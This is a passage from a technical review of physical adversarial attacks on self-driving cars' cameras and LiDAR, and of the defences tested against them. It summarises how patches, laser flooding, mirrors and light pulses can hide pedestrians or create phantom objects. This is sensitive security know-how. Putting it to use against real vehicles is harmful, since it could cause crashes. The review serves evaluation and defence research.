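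Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used a more realistic source of detections. They filmed full-size printed signs at the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m, split the distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range. In the simulator, they randomly deleted detections to match those rates. They tested five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None of the attacks caused a violation, although the best had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 71.2%.

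That average is misleading, as the team's own measurements for RP2 and the old detector YOLOv2 make clear.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Sign with RP2 detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The 71.2% is the plain average over all nine ranges. In five of them, the detector never found the sign even without the patch, yet these ranges were counted as about 100% ASR. Over the other four ranges, the patch's average ASR is 35%. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

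### Aiming at the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then built SysAdv, a stop-sign patch designed to attack the whole system, which was later used to test AdROD. A car at constant speed records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. Earlier attackers trained their patches on all sign sizes equally, but SysAdv weights each size by how often it appears. Its training also leaves out distances at which the car could no longer stop and concentrates on the stretch before that point. The team applied both changes to RP2 and to FTE, a 2022 attack.

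| Attack and detector | Average ASR, original and redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2%, 87.8% | 100% | Left out | Left out |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3%, 70.4% | 40% | 100% | Left out |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0%, 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks caused no violations in any of these cases. The team excluded speeds at which the car also ran clean signs, and it needed an extra smoothing step for the 10%. The ASR rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, but violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%. Small improvements at the component level can therefore cause many more violations if they come at the right distance.

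The zero violation rates for the original attacks are also uncertain, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 26% at that speed. The results also depend on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, the original FTE patch never succeeded with a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², but with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² it caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 m, so the car has to recognise the sign from further away, where this patch is more effective.

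The random deletions may also make the car less likely to misbehave. Apollo's tracker drops an object after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses the sign in 60% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is only about 5%. If the same misses come in one block, the tracker is far more likely to drop the sign.

Attacks on pedestrian detection affected the car more than attacks on stop-sign detection. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from detectors. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector. Redesigning the pattern raised the average to 82%. The finding that academic attacks don't affect the car therefore holds for the stop-sign attacks in these tests, but not for physical patches in general.

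### Four cars on a car-park roof

Unlike simulated cars, the cars people buy don't run open software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, borrowed or rented four recent cars, which were four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belongs to which car.

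The attackers knew nothing about the cars' networks, so they built hiding patches with RP2, SIB and FTE on two public detectors and relied on the patches transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both, so there were 30 combinations of patch, sign and car. The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park in bright sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the right moment.

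The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. The FTE paper had also reported success against one unnamed commercial car, but the FTE attack fooled none of these four.

Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One came from RP2, which had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. A production system can therefore be more vulnerable to a particular patch than academic detectors are, and academic results did not predict which patch that would be.

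### What the cars remember

To explain the many failures, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored its position until they passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an unseen object within about three seconds.

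This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create one. Suppose a car could normally see the sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs t seconds to memorise it. The approach then contains m = d/(v · t) chances to do so. If an attack works with probability f at each chance, independently of the others, then

P(hiding) = fᵐ and P(creating) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

An attacker must succeed every time to hide a sign but only once to create one. If each try succeeds with probability f = 0.7, an attacker with three tries can hide a sign in 34% of approaches and create one in 97%. The team applied its full formulas, which let f vary with distance, to measurements of printed signs on the detectors each attack was designed for. RP2's success rate fell from 57% to 7%, FTE's from 48% to 5% and SIB's from 87% to 45%.

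Only one of the four cars failed, and it had the memory, while the only car without the memory resisted every patch. These results give little support to memory as an explanation, though it is still plausible. Other differences between the cars' networks must have mattered at least as much.

The slow test speed also made the attack less likely to succeed. If a sign is visible from 30 m and memorising it takes one second, a car at 5 mph gets about 13 chances to do so, but a car at 35 mph gets only two. By the formula, a patch with f = 0.9 would succeed in 24% of slow approaches and 82% of fast ones. Some of the 28 failures might therefore become successes at road speed, although driving that fast on a roof would have been unsafe.

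The test also measured what appeared on the dashboard, not whether the car braked. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested one model each from four of them.

### Signs that aren't there

A later test on production cars fits the formula for creating signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that recognition systems detect as traffic signs. Their attack, DiffSign, fooled the sign recognition of cars from two leading brands in 97% of trials, across two types of sign and several positions. In a simulator, it caused a needless emergency stop in every run, while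 earlier attacks caused none.

The 97% comes from tests on two cars and two sign types, so it is limited evidence about other models. Whether such a pattern counts as an adversarial example also depends on what people see in it. In a user study by the same team, 68% of participants mistook patterns made by an earlier method for real traffic signs. A car that obeys a convincing fake makes the same mistake as a person, and anyone can already put up a fake stop sign. DiffSign is more worrying because its patterns are meant to look harmless to drivers and the police.

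There seem to be no comparable results for attacks that make the detector mistake one sign for another. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the outcome would depend on whether the car is designed to let a later reading overwrite the stored one, which they did not test. If it is, the attacker has to fool the car when it is close to the sign; otherwise, the attacker has to fool it at the first detection.

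### A pedestrian at 7 km/h

Physical tests can be very narrow, even though they sound more convincing than simulations. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch called P3A that hides people from detectors. In the physical test, one person stood still facing a car, with the patch on an A4 sheet on their chest. A phone inside the car filmed as it approached from 20 m away at about 7 km/h. The team later ran the video through detectors. The longest stretch in which the person was completely undetected was 69 frames, or 2.3 s, compared with at most 12 frames for three earlier patches.

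The 2.3 s detection gap can't be converted into 32 m of travel at 50 km/h, because the patch worked over a distance, not for a fixed time. The gap began when the car was about 4 m from the person. At 50 km/h, the car would cover that distance in 0.3 s and would need 13.8 m to stop, so it would have had to detect the person much earlier anyway.

At 7 km/h the last 4 m matter, since the car can stop in about 30 cm. But the whole approach takes about 10 s, or 300 frames, and no gap in detection lasted longer than 69 frames, so the detector must have found the person several times before the last 4 m. A tracker or a stored position might have kept the person on the car's object list. The test included neither, and no software controlled the brakes. The test is good evidence that a printed patch can stop a detector from finding a person at close range, for instance while a car is parking, but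 it provides little evidence about ordinary driving.

Cao and colleagues usefully point out that the usual ASR can count a person as hidden even when the detector has drawn a box around their upper body, although a car would still brake for that person. Their stricter score, PASR, counts a success only if no box touches the person at all. For one earlier patch tested on YOLOv3, the ASR was 52% but the PASR was 36%. P3A reached a PASR of 50%, and a patch of random noise reached 17%, so part of the effect does not depend on the patch's design. PASR is looser in another respect, because one missed person is enough for the whole image to count as a success. It is therefore higher than the ASR in some of the tests.

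### What each kind of test can show

| Means of testing | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded datasets | Error rates on thousands of identical images for every detector | What happens after the car brakes, since the recording doesn't change |
| Simulators | Whether the full software stops the car, at many speeds and in any weather | Whether a real camera would record the patch in the same way |
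| Hardware in the loop | Whether the car's own computer keeps up under attack | Real optics and light, if the images are artificial |
| Scale cars | A complete loop from camera to brakes at low risk | Behaviour at real speeds, distances and sign sizes |
| Closed tracks | Real brakes and printed patches at road speed | Much variety in traffic, weather and surroundings |
| Commercial vehicles | Whether a product on sale resists, including its private filters | Why it resists, or whether it will after the next update |

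In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's computer receives artificial sensor data from a simulator and sends its commands back. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car also carries out the commands. *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform for both kinds of test and for pure simulation. The platform is built on the CARLA simulator and includes 23 attacks on the image data and 10 on the surfaces of objects.

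Scale cars are cheap, but they have provided little evidence so far. The small laboratory car in the RACF study drove itself at 1 to 2 m/s. Gupta and Passerone mention another study with a model car, but that car was the object the detector had to find. A full-size research vehicle costs about $250,000 according to Shen and colleagues, which helps explain why Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in so few papers.

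Shen and colleagues also checked their simulator against real driving by comparing detections of a stop sign under the ShapeShifter attack in 20 real drives with those in a similar simulated scene. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider sufficient. But correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. If the simulator always reported half the real detection rate, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated car might miss stops that a real one would make. The check also covered only one attack on one type of sign. It supports using the simulator to rank attacks or find dangerous speeds, but not treating its violation rates as real-world rates.

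### Is the danger overstated?

The argument that academic work overstates the danger of attacks is based mostly on tests with stop signs. Published hiding patches with high attack success rates caused almost no violations in two simulation studies and mostly failed on four commercial cars. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that even a 98% success rate against the detector may not be enough to affect tracking. However, Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote both simulation studies and both tests of commercial cars, and no other group has repeated them on a similar scale, so these studies support each other less than their number suggests.

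Component tests can also understate the danger. In the white-box tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, SIB's fake stop sign fooled the detector only about a third as often as its hiding patch did. But with memory included, the fake sign had an estimated success rate of 88% and the hiding patch 45%. A test of the detector alone would also miss most of the delay from latency attacks, which arose in the tracker and led to simulated crashes. Component tests can miss weaknesses in defences too. Wu and colleagues found that AdROD's on-demand mode missed some simulated stops at 40 km/h. None of the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed attacked the networks for prediction or planning, so failures that start there had hardly been studied by 2022.

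On this evidence, the older stop-sign stickers are less concerning than their attack success rates suggest, and false signs and hidden pedestrians are more concerning. None of these studies tested a driverless taxi, so we can't say much with confidence about how these attacks would affect one.

Researchers without a car could make component tests far more informative by reporting the ASR for each distance alongside the detection rate for the clean object, as well as the longest run of consecutive misses. Anyone who knows a car's speed, brakes and tracker settings could then estimate whether it would stop.

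## How robust is perception in three dimensions?

The tests with stop signs and pedestrians measured whether a camera-based system detected an object. A car also needs to determine how far away the object is. LiDAR measures this distance, while software estimates it from camera images. Attackers can interfere with both, sometimes using equipment as simple as a mirror.

### From laser echoes to a box

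A LiDAR times the echo of each laser pulse. If the echo returns after a time t, the reflecting surface is at a distance of

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a new LiDAR chip, points out a basic weakness of this method. Any light that arrives while the receiver is listening looks like a genuine echo.

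Each LiDAR echo becomes one point, and distant objects return very few. If a LiDAR measures every 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 350 points at 10 m, but only about 22 at 40 m.

Unlike pixels, the points have no fixed order and form no regular grid, as Kim and Kaur explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024). Convolutional networks need a grid, so many LiDAR detectors create one:

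1. Divide the space around the car into cells. These are either small boxes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars).
2. Turn each point into a list of numbers with a small network, then combine the lists within each cell, often by keeping the largest value at each position.
3. Process the grid with a larger network. With pillars, the grid is a picture of the scene from above.
4. Output boxes, each with a position, three dimensions, a direction, a class and a confidence score.

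Keeping the largest value makes the order of the points irrelevant, but it also lets one extreme point set a value for the whole cell.

### Measuring a change to a point cloud

A limit on pixel changes works because the original and altered images contain the same pixels. An attack on a point cloud can add or delete points, so there may be no matching pairs to compare. Researchers often use the Chamfer distance instead. For an original cloud P with |P| points and an altered cloud Q with |Q| points, it is

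D(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σ min ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ min ‖q − p‖²

The first sum takes every point p in P and finds the squared distance to its nearest neighbour in Q. The second does the same in the other direction. The attacker then looks for a cloud that solves

minimise over Q: L_attack(Q) + λ · D(P, Q)

L_attack is small when the detector makes the desired error, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change small.

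The Chamfer distance can be small even when a point cloud has changed a lot. In a cloud of 1,000 points, moving one point 1 m away from all the others gives a distance of about 0.001 m², the same as moving every point by 2.2 cm. In a full scan of 100,000 points, a pedestrian may account for 100. If each of those points is half a metre from the nearest remaining point, deleting the pedestrian gives a Chamfer distance of 0.00025 m².

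An attacker outside the car also faces physical limits. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a LiDAR fires its pulses at predetermined angles, so a false echo can only move a point closer or farther along the same line. The false echo must be stronger than the real one. In that study, attackers could place at most about 200 points. An attacker who uses a physical object can only create points on surfaces that the laser reaches.

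### Moved, added and deleted points

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two older and two recent detectors against four white-box attacks and one black-box attack, all of which alter the LiDAR scan in software.

Moving existing points did the most damage to CenterPoint, an older detector that uses voxels. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, this cut the average precision for cars by 65.5%. An attack on the network's internal features cut it by 16.6%, deleting points by 15.1% and adding points by 3.9%. The black-box attack had almost no effect. Adding points harmed the detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists much more than that of cars, with a loss of 21.9%, perhaps because these objects have fewer points.

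Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are more accurate than their predecessors on clean scans but just as vulnerable. On clean nuScenes scans, the most accurate of the four detectors has an mAP of 70.5 out of 100, and the least accurate has 35.9. Voxel detectors were more vulnerable to moved points than pillar detectors were.

The study's attack success rate leaves out objects that the detector missed before the attack, which avoids the inflated averages of some stop-sign studies. However, it counts a correct detection as a success for the attacker if the confidence falls below 0.15. The attacks also change the data directly, so they show how fragile the networks are but not what an attacker at the roadside could do.

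Almutairi and Barnawi give a 40% transfer rate for newer 3D attacks. This figure probably comes from AdvPC, an attack that Hamdi and colleagues published in 2020. But Hamdi's team reported that AdvPC raised the success rate on unseen networks by at most 40% over earlier attacks, which is not a typical success rate. They measured this on single computer-designed objects, which are much simpler than road scans.

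More recent attacks transfer more broadly, although no single percentage describes how well 3D attacks transfer. Gupta and Passerone describe a universal pattern of altered voxels that fits scans of any size and affects several 3D detectors. They also describe an object, designed using only the networks' final outputs, that misled seven 3D networks on three datasets when placed in a scene and withstood common defences. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know the exact network.

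### Hiding a pedestrian with a laser

Early laser attacks relied on the LiDAR being predictable. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used a Velodyne VLP-16, which fires its pulses in a fixed sequence. An attacker who knows the sequence can time false pulses so that points appear in chosen places.

The attack in the 2020 study created phantom cars without any knowledge of the network, with an average success rate of about 80%. Detectors learn to accept cars with few points because distant or half-hidden cars return few. The attack exploited this, since detectors also accept a sparse phantom directly in front of the vehicle, where a real car would return far more points.

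Lasers can also hide objects from LiDAR. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), the attacker sends false echoes that appear to come from closer than the LiDAR's minimum distance. The system discards them, and the real obstacle's echoes disappear too. This attack also needs the fixed sequence.

Many newer LiDARs randomize the timing of their pulses. Some also use fingerprinting, in which they send pulses in pairs with a random interval between them and accept an echo only if the interval matches. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

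A study presented at NDSS in 2024, summarised in *Navigating Threats* (2024), showed that these features block some attacks but not others. Random timing makes it very hard to inject a chosen shape. But high-frequency removal, which floods the receiver with rapid pulses, still works because it needs no synchronisation. It puts false echoes in almost every measurement, so the points scatter at random and the real object is lost. This attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting.

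The same group built a stronger version for Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025. Suppose the LiDAR tolerates an error of T_α in the interval between its two pulses, and the attacker's pulses are T_A apart. The chance of passing the check is then, ideally,

min(1, T_α / T_A)

Faster pulses match the secret interval more often, but they overheat the laser. The adaptive version of the attack fires the laser only when the LiDAR scans the target. In stationary tests on two commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting, it removed 96% and 100% of the points in the target area, compared with at most about 20% for the original attack.

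Sato and colleagues also tested both attacks on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane, while a roadside device tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 m away. The table gives the results at 60 km/h. Its figures for misses without an attack are derived from the detection rates in the paper.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed without attack | Livox Horizon: ASR, original attack | Hesai AT128: missed without attack | Hesai AT128: ASR, adaptive attack |
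|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

On the Livox Horizon, which apparently has no fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian in almost every frame until the car was 20 m away. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 m. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs roughly 20 m to brake, even before counting reaction time.

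The result for the AT128, which has fingerprinting, is much less clear. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 m, but a car can still stop if it detects the pedestrian soon after coming within that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the difficulty of receiving the LiDAR's light, which the attacker needs to time the attack, and they expect better equipment to help the attacker.

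They also attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware. It normally stopped 7 m before an inflatable car, but the original removal attack made it hit the car at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall of injected points. Both tests used an older LiDAR with a fixed sequence and a detector that grouped neighbouring points without a neural network. The tests show that a laser can make a real vehicle crash, but they did not cover the newer sensors and networks that a robotaxi may use.

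Laser spoofing can also make a car misjudge its own position, since many cars locate themselves by matching LiDAR scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents such an attack, but it assumes the attacker knows the scan pattern.

### Objects, mirrors and bent light

An attacker can also fool LiDAR with a specially shaped object, without using a laser or timing the attack. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes one such object that hid a whole vehicle from LiDAR detection 80% of the time when placed on its roof. The object adds points where cars normally have none, and the detector no longer recognises the rest of the vehicle.

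Attackers can also exploit gaps in the point cloud. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a gap behind it, like a shadow. *Invisible but Detected* describes an attack that uses mirror sheets to create false shadows, which detectors mistake for signs of an object. In physical tests at 10 m, it fooled the PointPillars detector in up to 100% of cases and SECOND-IoU in 98%.

An upright mirror can make LiDAR detect a phantom, an object that isn't where it appears to be. If the laser travels 5 m to a mirror and another 5 m to a parked car, the LiDAR places that car 10 m away in the mirror's direction. The mirror can also hide a real obstacle behind it by deflecting the pulses that would have hit the obstacle. Yahia and colleagues tested both effects on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). A 0.18 m² mirror costing less than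 $60 produced phantoms that the detector labelled "vehicle" with 74% confidence. Such errors led to emergency braking and collisions. The attack doesn't use a pattern computed for a particular network, so changing the network may not help.

*A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* uses water mist and smoke as interference. It records real LiDAR scans of both and trains a generative network to imitate them.

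In the best paper at VehicleSec 2026, Calipari and colleagues altered the sensor's view instead of the road. They used a film that bends light by a fixed angle, which shifts the apparent direction of everything the sensor records through it. A 20° shift would make an object 20 m straight ahead appear 6.8 m to the side, about two lanes away. The detector's confidence hardly changed because the objects still looked normal, but the shift disrupted lane detection and the car's estimate of its own movement, which could send the car into the opposite lane. The team confirmed the effect on a research vehicle. However, an attacker would have to cover the sensor, which is harder than placing an object beside the road.

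### Wrong distances from cameras

A car with two cameras side by side can calculate distance from the small difference between their images. If a point appears s pixels further left in the right-hand image, its distance is

Z = f · B / s

where B is the distance between the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose B is 0.3 m and f is 1,000. A point 20 m away then has a shift of 15 pixels. The software finds this shift by searching for the matching spot in the second image.

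Stripes make the search ambiguous. If the pattern repeats every five pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and get a shift of 20 or 10 pixels instead of 15. The object then seems to be 15 or 30 m away.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it seemed close enough to trigger automatic braking. The pattern can be small, and a striped fence may cause the same error by accident.

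The team gave traditional algorithms an extra check that recognises repetition and avoids the wrong match, and modified the design of AI models. This addresses the cause more directly than training on more striped images. The team tested the remedies in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement contains no success rates for the attack or the defences.

Other patterns target the neural networks that many cars use for this matching. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a texture covering an object made its estimated depth blend into the background, and a full perception system missed the obstacle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratches on one camera's lens created streaks of light that shifted the estimated depth, even though the second camera was clean.

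Many cars combine the views of several cameras into a map of the scene from above, called a bird's-eye view. Each pixel gives a direction but no distance, so the network has to infer where on the map an object belongs. *AdvRoad*, which Gupta and Passerone describe, exploits this weakness by using natural-looking posters on the road to make the network detect objects that aren't there. *The Meeseeks Mesh* (2025) makes the network misjudge or miss vehicles by placing an object near them, without changing the vehicles' surfaces.

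Even a fixed pattern can create apparent movement. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a pattern on another vehicle looks different from each angle as the cars move past each other. In one case, the detected box was off by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 m in three consecutive frames. The other vehicle seemed to drift into the victim car's path, and the victim car braked hard. A tracker can normally smooth out a single bad frame, but this steady drift looks like real motion.

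### Removing suspicious points

Almutairi and Barnawi also wrote that simple strategies such as random sampling and denoising easily stop early 3D attacks, although newer attacks can break existing defences. Random sampling keeps only part of the cloud, in the hope that the remaining false points no longer work together. Statistical outlier removal calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if

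average distance > μ + α · σ

where μ is the mean of these averages over the whole cloud, σ is their standard deviation and α sets how strict the filter is.

DUP-Net, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2019, combines outlier removal with a network that adds points. It worked well against attacks that move points but poorly against attacks that delete them. In 2020 Sun and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against DUP-Net and another point-cloud defence, and reported success rates of 100%. Simple point filters are therefore vulnerable to adaptive attacks, as simple image filters are.

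Most of these results come from classifiers that handle single objects with evenly spaced points. On the road, the gaps between points grow with distance, so a filter tuned for nearby objects may delete the points of distant ones. Random sampling that keeps half the points leaves the pedestrian at 40 m with 11 instead of 22. Filters also can't restore a person whose points a laser has already removed.

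### Looking for impossible shadows

A more robust approach is to check whether the scene makes physical sense. A real car blocks the laser, so there should be few or no points directly behind it. The LiDAR still measures the road behind a phantom made of injected points, because the phantom doesn't block the laser.

CARLO, a defence from the 2020 phantom-car study, uses such checks. It cut the average attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector that learns similar information cut it to about 2.3%. Shadow-Catcher, which Hau and colleagues presented in 2021, checks for a plausible shadow behind each detected object. It identified anomalous shadows with more than 94% accuracy and resisted attacks designed to defeat it.

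These checks need a detected object to examine, so they can't reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed. A phantom car created by a mirror may also pass them, because the mirror reflects the real car together with its shadow. *Invisible but Detected* proposes a separate check, BB-Validator, for false shadows made with mirror sheets. The paper reports a 100% success rate with little loss of detection accuracy.

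### Pulses that an attacker can't predict

Random pulse timing, a protection built into newer LiDARs, stops injected shapes but not flooding. This mostly explains why researchers seem to disagree about how well such built-in protection works. *D-SLAMSpoof* calls random timing effective, while *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) warns that neither random timing nor fingerprinting reliably prevents a car from missing pedestrians.

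Sato and colleagues recommend stronger fingerprints, but these require more pulses per measurement. The extra pulses either need more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, or leave less power for each pulse, which shortens the sensor's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* presents a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. Its threat model assumes that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters, which is the right assumption for an adaptive test.

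*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* aims to repair a scan after it has been jammed. An ordinary LiDAR reports only the distances it has calculated. The full waveform records how the received light varied over time, so it may still contain the real echo among the false ones.

Recognising a flood of pulses should be much easier than repairing the scan, since the scattered points look unlike any normal scene. The car could then slow down. As with latency attacks, this prevents a crash but lets an attacker stop traffic.

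### Training on attacked 3D data

Adversarial training works in three dimensions much as it does for images. Sun and colleagues (2020) found that it is less effective when a model keeps only the largest value when combining points. Combining them differently raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained PointNet classifier under attack from 18.5% to 47.0%, still below half, without reducing its accuracy on clean data.

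*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) trained bird's-eye-view detectors further on 500 attacked samples, which made them more resistant to the same kind of camouflage. But in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, recalculating the scratches for a network trained this way was enough to defeat it. Removing lens flare from the image reduced the error but could also erase real parts of the scene.

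Randomising the detector's weights, as AdROD does for cameras, might make such recalculation harder. Published tests of this idea on LiDAR detectors are hard to find.

| Defence | Best reported protection | Cost | Result against adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUP-Net | Good against moved points | Extra filtering; may lose distant objects | 100% attack success |
| CARLO | Phantom attack success cut from about 80% to 5.5% | Extra work for every object | Erased objects bypass it |
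| Shadow-Catcher | Over 94% accuracy on anomalous shadows | 3–21 ms per object | Withstood attacks on the shadow check |
| Random pulse timing | Blocks synchronised attacks | No network processing | Flooding works without synchronisation |
| Fingerprinting | Original removal attack succeeded 2.1% of the time | Limits on laser power and range | 96–100% of points removed in stationary tests |
| Adversarial training (PointNet) | 47.0% accuracy under attack | No clean loss or extra pass | Over half of answers still wrong |

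Shadow-Catcher checks one object quickly, but a busy street has many. Checking 20 objects one after another would take between 60 and 420 ms, while a typical LiDAR completes a scan every 100 ms. The car could check the objects in its path first, since a phantom on the pavement is unlikely to make it brake.

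## Do more sensors make the car harder to fool?

A patch on a stop sign or a laser aimed at a LiDAR can fool one kind of sensor without affecting the others. A car with several kinds of sensors could compare their results and reject one that disagrees with the rest. This helps less the more often the sensors fail together.

### What a vote is worth

Suppose each of three sensors misses a pedestrian 10% of the time, and the car believes whatever at least two of them report. If the sensors fail independently, the vote goes wrong when exactly two fail or when all three do:

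P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Sensors are rarely that independent. In a common-cause failure, one event makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. Suppose a fifth of each sensor's failures come from such an event, for example thick fog. The event then defeats all three sensors 2% of the time, and each sensor fails by itself about 8% of the time. With p at 0.08, the formula above gives 1.8%, so the vote now fails in

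P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.018 = 3.8%

of cases.

| Number of sensors | Vote fails, independent sensors | Vote fails, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The rate in the last column can't fall below 2%, however many sensors the manufacturer adds. An attacker tries to cause such a shared failure on purpose. If one attack fools all three sensors, the vote fails every time and the extra sensors give no protection.

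The rule for combining sensor reports matters too. If each of three independent sensors misses a pedestrian 10% of the time, a car that brakes whenever any one of them reports an object misses a pedestrian only 0.1% of the time. But if each sensor also reports an object that isn't there 10% of the time, the car brakes for nothing in 27% of cases. Requiring all three sensors to agree reduces needless braking to 0.1% of cases but raises missed pedestrians to 27%.

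### Copies and different kinds

Extra sensors of the same kind help when one breaks or gets dirty. They help much less against an attacker who has studied that kind of sensor, as Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) point out in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*. Two cameras that feed copies of the same network will probably both misread the same adversarial patch.

Different kinds of sensors are harder to fool with a single attack, but they only partly duplicate each other. LiDAR and radar can confirm that something is standing in the road, but they can't read a speed limit or tell a red light from a green one. A car with one camera, one LiDAR and one radar therefore relies on the camera alone for the colour of a traffic light.

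The usual objection to using different kinds of sensors is cost. Cameras are cheap compared with LiDAR and radar, which is why many vehicles rely on them, according to Khan and colleagues. Each additional kind also needs its own software, calibration and computing time. Since nobody has publicly traced a crash to an adversarial example, security alone may not justify the expense. But LiDAR and radar help in darkness, and radar helps in fog, so a manufacturer may want them anyway.

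### Can one light disable several cameras?

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them so both bright and dark areas show detail. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes the light stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption in *Lights, Camera, Attack* with a pulsed light that reaches the exposures unequally. The merged picture can then be darker, even though the attacker has added light.

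The team tested eight devices, one at a time. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third from a Wyze security camera lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with frames taken under a steady light. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places. A camera with HDR switched off also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so part of the effect does not depend on HDR.

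The eighth device was the comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit that runs the open-source software openpilot. With the car parked and the light 3 m ahead, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead, surrounded by glare. The screen normally shows a green path, or a red one if something blocks the way, but under attack it showed neither. The team couldn't see what the driving software had computed, so the test doesn't show that a moving car would have hit the cone.

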